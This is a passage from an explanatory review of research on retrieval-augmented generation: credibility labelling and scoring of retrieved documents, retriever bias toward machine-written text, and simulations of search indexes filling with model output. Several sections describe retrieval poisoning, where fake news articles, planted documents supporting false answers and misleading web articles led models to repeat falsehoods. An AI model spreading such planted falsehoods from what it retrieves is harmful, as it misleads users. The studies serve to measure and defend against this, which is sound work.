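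That comparison mixes the effect of discarding with the effect of training. When the model is held fixed, discarding low-rated documents helps on some questions and hurts on others. ChatGPT scored 42.2% on HotpotQA with labelled documents and 37.2% after discarding. On the time-sensitive questions, it scored 67.3% with labels and 76.9% after discarding, and all the other untrained models also did better there after discarding. An outdated report is mostly misleading, so little is lost by removing it. Testing CAG-7B itself with the low-rated documents removed would have separated the two effects.

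On the quiz, discarding should have removed every fake article, but ChatGPT then scored 29.1%, worse than with the fakes present and labelled. The labelling rule may explain this, because a genuine article that the retriever rated only weakly relevant would also get a low label and be discarded with the fakes.

In tests by Jiang and colleagues, removing documents with low credibility scores made little difference when the model could already see the scores. With scores from a language model, Llama3-8B answered 38.5% of HotpotQA questions correctly when it saw the scores, and 38.6% when the system also removed low-scoring documents.

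### The need for accurate labels

To test how much the labels limited their models, Pan and colleagues replaced SPLADE's ratings with perfect ones, marking the passages that support the answer as high and everything else as low. On MuSiQue, CAG-7B rose from 34.0% to 62.6% and CAG-13B from 40.8% to 65.6%, but the gain on ASQA was only about 1 point. Perfect labels almost point to the answer, so real systems should not be expected to reach these scores. The results still support the researchers' conclusion that labelling accuracy is the main limit on the method.

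Jiang and colleagues found a similar limit in a model with no credibility training. One false document per question cut Llama3-8B's HotpotQA score from 49.9% to 19.3%. Adding ideal credibility scores to the prompt raised it to 48.4%, but the language model's scores raised it only to 38.5%. That scoring model was fairly good, with an AUC of 0.86, so it would rank a random genuine document above a random false one about 86% of the time.

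*CrEst* takes a different approach and estimates credibility without judging any document on its own. It turns the documents into vectors and assumes that an unseen "true" document lies close to most of them. Let e_i be the expected squared distance between document i and the true one, and δ_ij that between documents i and j. If the documents' errors are unrelated, then δ_ij = e_i + e_j. Three documents give three such equations, which yield

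e_i = (δ_ij + δ_ik − δ_jk)/2

Document i's credibility score is 1/e_i. If the squared distance is 2 between documents A and B and 10 from each of them to C, then e is 1 for A and B and 9 for C. A and B therefore score 1, and C scores 1/9.

In tests with three models and five datasets, the version that puts these scores in the prompt improved accuracy in 14 of 15 cases. Mistral 7B's accuracy on HotpotQA, for instance, rose from 43% to 50%. Part of the gain may come from voting, because this version queries the model several times with scores from different embedding models and keeps the answer closest to the rest.

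If A and B in the example repeat the same false story and C is the genuine report, the arithmetic is unchanged and C still gets the lowest score. The researchers acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable, but consider this rare in practice. The hardest version of the news quiz meets this condition, since three of four articles are fake.

Repetition can mislead a model even when it is given the source of each claim. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting tables of facts about fictional people, places and organisations. Without any training or instruction on credibility, most models preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media users. But when a table from a social media user appeared twice, all the models preferred it to the government's version. Attributing a single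 copy to two users had much less effect, so the repeated text swayed the models more than the number of people behind it. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference.

The labelling rule starts from a relevance rating, which has its own biases. Lin and several colleagues from the credibility paper found one in a study of multilingual RAG, *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2026). They retrieved 50 passages per question from Wikipedia in 13 languages and had a reranker choose five. Well over half of the chosen passages were in English or the language of the question. For the question "Who plays the blue lady in The Fifth Element?", the top five were all in the question's language and did not help, while the passage that answered it ranked tenth and was in another language. Under the labelling rule, such a passage could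 get a low label however good its source.

To estimate the harm from language bias, the researchers grouped the 50 passages by language, had the model answer from each group separately and kept the best answer. Llama-3.1-8B's score, which measures how much of the reference answer's text appears in the response, rose from 48.9 to 63.6. This overstates the harm, since using the reference answer to pick the best of several attempts would raise any score. Even questions in English gained 9 points. A second finding, which does not depend on that method, is that the rerankers' relevance scores had a correlation of less than 0.2 with answer quality, so they were a weak guide to which passages would help.

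Wang and colleagues then retrained the rerankers to favour passages from which several language models had produced correct answers, regardless of the language the passages were written in. This reduced the bias but improved the final answers by only 1 to 2 points.

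## Simulating a search index that fills with machine-written text

In the simulation by Xiaoyang Chen and colleagues, the document collection keeps growing because the models' answers are added to it. The benchmark and the training experiment both use fixed collections.

### How the loop works

The 800 questions included 200 each from Natural Questions, WebQ, TriviaQA and PopQA. Before the first round, five models each generated a background document of about 100 words for every question, without retrieval. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, LLaMA2-13B-Chat, Qwen-14B-Chat, Baichuan2-13B-Chat and ChatGLM3-6B. The researchers added these documents to a collection of human-written text.

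In each round, a retriever picked five documents per question from the enlarged collection. Each model read them and wrote a new document that answered the question, so one round added 4,000 documents to the index. The researchers ran the loop with BM25, three dense retrievers and six combinations of a retriever and a reranker.

The name "Spiral of Silence" comes from a theory of public opinion that Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann published in 1974. According to the theory, people who think they hold a minority view keep quiet to avoid isolation. This makes the majority view look stronger, so more people fall silent. Xiaoyang Chen and colleagues keep the roles of media and time but replace the individual's willingness to speak with "passive silencing". The analogy is loose because nobody in the simulation decides to keep quiet. The human-written documents stay in the index but rank too low for a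 model to read them.

### Worse retrieval, steady answers

At first, the added documents mostly improved retrieval:

| First round | Natural Questions: Acc@5 before and after | Natural Questions: machine-written share of top five | TriviaQA: Acc@5 before and after | TriviaQA: machine-written share of top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 49.0% → 57.5% | 34.1% | 62.5% → 82.0% | 57.6% |
| Contriever | 68.0% → 68.5% | 72.8% | 68.0% → 83.5% | 80.1% |
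| LLM-Embedder | 75.5% → 75.5% | 68.2% | 67.5% → 81.0% | 75.3% |
| BGE-base | 77.0% → 73.0% | 80.7% | 69.5% → 81.5% | 85.6% |

The improvement did not last, and Acc@5 fell from the first round to the tenth by an average of 21.4% on Natural Questions and 19.4% on PopQA. These appear to be relative changes, since the researchers describe BM25's rise from 62.5% to 82.0% as 31.2%. By the tenth round, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results on every dataset and the top five documents had become more alike in wording, but the models' EM scores had hardly changed.

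Acc@5 fell without a matching fall in EM because correct documents disappeared mainly from the results for questions that the models were already getting wrong. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the top five documents contain the answer for those 60 and for 15 others. Acc@5 is 75% and EM is 60%. The model's wrong answers to the 15 questions enter the index and push the correct documents out of the top five. Acc@5 falls to 60%, but EM stays at 60% because the model had not been using those documents. For the other 60 questions, the top five fill up with correct documents, which does not raise Acc@5 because the answer was already there.

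By the tenth round, the five documents almost always contained the answer when the model was right and almost never when it was wrong. Between late rounds, the models' answers changed from wrong to right, or back, on fewer than 1% of questions. The EM score therefore stayed steady even though the index had become less useful. A person or a better model searching it would no longer find the correct document for many of the questions that the models had got wrong.

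### Better models, planted errors and filters

The researchers ran a variant with BM25 to see whether better models would change the outcome. Small models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters wrote the documents in the first three rounds, 7-billion-parameter models wrote them in the fourth, and GPT-3.5-Turbo and two models with 13 and 14 billion parameters wrote them in the last three.

| Improving models, with BM25 | Natural Questions, round 1 | Natural Questions, round 10 | WebQ, round 1 | WebQ, round 10 |
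|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acc@20 | 68.5% | 47.5% | 66.0% | 58.5% |
| EM | 29.5% | 33.7% | 35.5% | 44.2% |
| Human-written share of top five | 77.7% | 5.8% | 87.0% | 19.2% |

Answers improved, probably because the later models were more capable, but retrieval still got worse. Early text also remained among the top results. In the tenth round, documents written by the 0.5-billion-parameter model made up 12.5% of the top-five results on Natural Questions, while those written by the 14-billion-parameter model made up 0.9%.

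In another variant, the researchers replaced the first batch of documents with ones meant to support a false answer. They did this only once, before the first round. GPT-3.5 judged that between 48% and 64% of these documents, depending on the dataset, supported the intended answer. As in RGB's false-facts test, the models often repeated the false answers, and did so more often than they gave the correct ones on Natural Questions and PopQA. The models recovered slightly in later rounds, but most of the damage persisted. The damage was smallest with BM25, which put fewer planted documents in the top places than the dense retrievers did.

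Xiaoyang Chen and colleagues also tried two filters. The first let through only documents that a detector of ChatGPT text classified as human-written. On Natural Questions, this kept the human-written share of the top five above 30% after ten rounds. But answers became less accurate on all four datasets, and the average EM score on TriviaQA fell by more than 14%. The researchers suspect that the filter removed useful human-written text. Accuracy probably also fell because the filter removed machine-written documents that had supplied many correct answers on TriviaQA.

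The second filter compared the wording of the top five documents, regardless of authorship. If the wording overlapped too much, the filter dropped the most repetitive document and moved up the next in the ranking. Answers stayed as accurate as before or improved, but the filter preserved little human-written text. The human-written share continued to fall with either filter.

### How much of the dominance is built in

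By the tenth round, the index contains 50 machine-written documents for each question, all meant to answer it. Even an unbiased retriever could fill the top 50 results with them. The simulation adds no new human-written text, so its design partly explains why the share of human-written text falls.

The first round is better evidence, because the index then held only five machine-written documents per question. BGE-base still gave them about four of the top five places. But these documents were written specifically to answer the questions, and they competed with passages that people had written for other purposes. Xiaoyang Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the high ranks might reflect actual relevance as well as bias.

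Source bias is the narrower tendency of a retriever to rank machine-written text above human-written text of similar content. Measuring it requires pairs of texts with the same meaning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 rewrite the documents in eight datasets and GPT-4 rewrite the questions for their study of word-matching retrievers, *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*

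BM25 and three similar methods ranked human-written documents higher when people had written the questions. With GPT-4's versions, this preference weakened or reversed. On ANTIQUE, a set of informal forum questions, BM25's score fell from 0.366 to 0.014, on a scale where 1 means a complete preference for human-written text and −1 a complete preference for machine-written text. Word-matching retrievers therefore favour documents whose vocabulary resembles that of the question, and have no fixed bias towards either source.

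Huang, Chen and colleagues prove this for a method called query likelihood, which scores a document by how probable it makes the words of the question. If P_Q and P_D are the word frequencies in the questions and the documents, the average score is at most

−KL(P_Q ‖ P_D) + Σ P_Q(w) log P_Q(w)

KL measures how far the two sets of frequencies differ, and the sum over all words w depends only on the questions, so the limit is highest when the documents use words with the same frequencies as the questions. In the experiments, the difference in KL between the two kinds of text predicted each method's preference, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. In RAG systems where the model writes its own search queries, the advantage BM25 usually gives human-written text would therefore shrink.

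Neural retrievers can acquire source bias in training. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human-written passages with machine-written versions. The five retrievers trained on relevance labels, which mark the passages that answer a question, favoured machine-written text on every dataset, though the difference was not always statistically significant. General-purpose and unsupervised retrievers gave mixed results.

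Retrievers learn this preference for machine-written text from their training data. Passages labelled "relevant" tend to be more fluent and use slightly more specific words than the rest, and machine-written text differs from human-written text in the same ways. A retriever can therefore learn to treat fluency as a sign of relevance. When the researchers trained three unsupervised retrievers on such labels, all three shifted towards machine-written text. However, fluency itself correlated only very weakly with retrieval scores (−0.033 to −0.021), so other features of the text probably matter too.

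The researchers reduced the bias in two ways. One was to change the training examples, so that the "irrelevant" passages were ones that people had marked as relevant to other questions. This cut the average bias from −0.097 to −0.023 on a similar scale but made retrieval less accurate. The other needs no retraining. If v is a passage's vector and n is the average direction from human-written to machine-written text, scaled to length 1, the corrected vector is

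v′ = v − ⟨v, n⟩n

where ⟨v, n⟩ measures how far v points in that direction. On five datasets, this left between 10% and 67% of the original bias, depending on the retriever.

The measured biases are too small to explain most of the dominance of machine-written text in the simulation. On Natural Questions, BGE's score of −0.078 corresponds to a machine-written share of about 54% of the top five, with higher ranks counting for more, but the share for BGE-base was 80.7% in the first round of the simulation. Before training on relevance labels, Contriever ranked human-written text higher on this dataset. After training, it ranked machine-written text only slightly higher, with a share of about 52%, compared with 72.8% in the simulation. The setups differ, but the gap suggests that the machine-written documents ranked high mainly because models had written them for those exact questions. Websites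 that mass-produce pages for popular searches do something similar, so the simulation is still relevant to the web.

### Two later simulations

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) modelled such websites more directly. The researchers, from the search company NAVER, collected ten web pages from Google for each of 1,000 questions. They added one machine-written document per question in each of 20 rounds, until these made up 67% of the pool. GPT-5-nano wrote the documents in two versions. In the first, it combined the web pages into polished articles full of search keywords. In the second, it wrote misleading articles without using the pages and replaced facts with false ones.

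The table gives the machine-written share of the top ten results, with BM25 and with GPT-5-nano as the ranker:

| Machine-written share of the pool | 33% | 50% | 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished articles, BM25 | 42.9% | 68.1% | 81.0% |
| Polished articles, language model as ranker | 45.1% | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| Misleading articles, BM25 | 14.0% | 24.3% | 19.0% |
| Misleading articles, language model as ranker | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.09% |

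A neutral ranker would have given the polished articles 67% of the places at the end, so both rankers gave them about 13 or 14 percentage points more. Answer accuracy stayed close to its starting level of 68%, as it had in the Spiral of Silence simulation. But a stronger model judged 66.8% of the polished articles factually correct, compared with 51.7% of the original pages, so a retriever could favour the polished articles without any source bias.

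At the same 67% share of the pool, the misleading articles took only 19% of BM25's top ten, so machine authorship alone does not secure a high rank. The language model kept them out almost entirely, which Yu and colleagues interpret as detecting and suppressing poor documents. Simple fact-checking can't explain this, though, since 38.4% of the misleading articles were judged correct. Even with BM25, the answers almost never cited them, and accuracy fell only from 68% to 66%.

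In *RAG Collapse* (2026), Druck and Smith studied how varied a model's answers are. They work for Graphite, a marketing company with a tool for tracking prompts and a commercial interest in showing that published articles can change AI answers. Most of their 1,019 questions ask for comparisons of products, brands or people, and marketers try to influence such comparisons.

In each round, a model answered a question ten times using web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. The model then expanded one or more of its answers into articles. These replaced some or all of the pages, or joined them in a searchable pool. Druck and Smith counted a run as collapsed when all ten answers named the same items or, for questions that didn't call for a list, when every pair of answers they sampled said the same thing. Of 1,528 runs, 1,216 (79.6%) collapsed. The rate was about 75% in the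 1,002 runs with a searchable pool, the most realistic design. Without added articles, the answers did not collapse.

When asked "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", GPT-5.2 at first named xQc in half of its answers and often named Ninja. After five rounds, every answer included xQc and none included Ninja. Other runs of the same question settled on different names, so the outcome depended partly on which answers happened to become articles. This process differs from model collapse, in which models deteriorate because developers train them on model output.

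A model's own articles had far more influence than other machine-written text. In one analysis, models cited 38.9% of the articles they had written, 9.4% of other machine-written pages and 7.4% of human-written ones. After controlling for eight measures of quality, Druck and Smith found that models cited their own articles at a rate about 26 percentage points higher, while machine authorship alone made no difference. GPT-5.2 supplied the quality scores. The experiment can't show whether models favour their own style or agree with their own answers. Like the Spiral of Silence simulation, it also leaves out new human-written pages.

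### Machine-written text in real search results

The most comprehensive estimate of AI-generated text on the web comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least connected.

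Signs of AI authorship are more common among new pages. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) covers 490,000 English-language pages. In its July 2026 sample, Pew found these signs in more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. That figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which are not a random sample of the web.

Search engines do not show a random sample of websites. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025 and classified 18,169 of the sites that appeared. They found that 13.6% consisted mostly of machine-written text, and about two-thirds of the searches returned at least one such site in the top 20. Both figures are lower bounds because the detector misses text from the newest models. An earlier study from the same project, *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?*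 (2025), found no significant evidence that Bing ranked such sites lower than others.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four AI systems. Of the cited sources that a detector could check, it classified about 16% as machine-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Druck and Smith report a much higher share for ChatGPT, 42.7% in June 2026, but they used a different detector, counted pages of mixed authorship and asked mostly commercial questions. On their non-commercial questions, the share was 27.5%.

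All these shares are well below the simulation's, where machine-written text came to make up more than 90% of the top 50. But Visokay and colleagues found that the share of machine-written text on the web has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.
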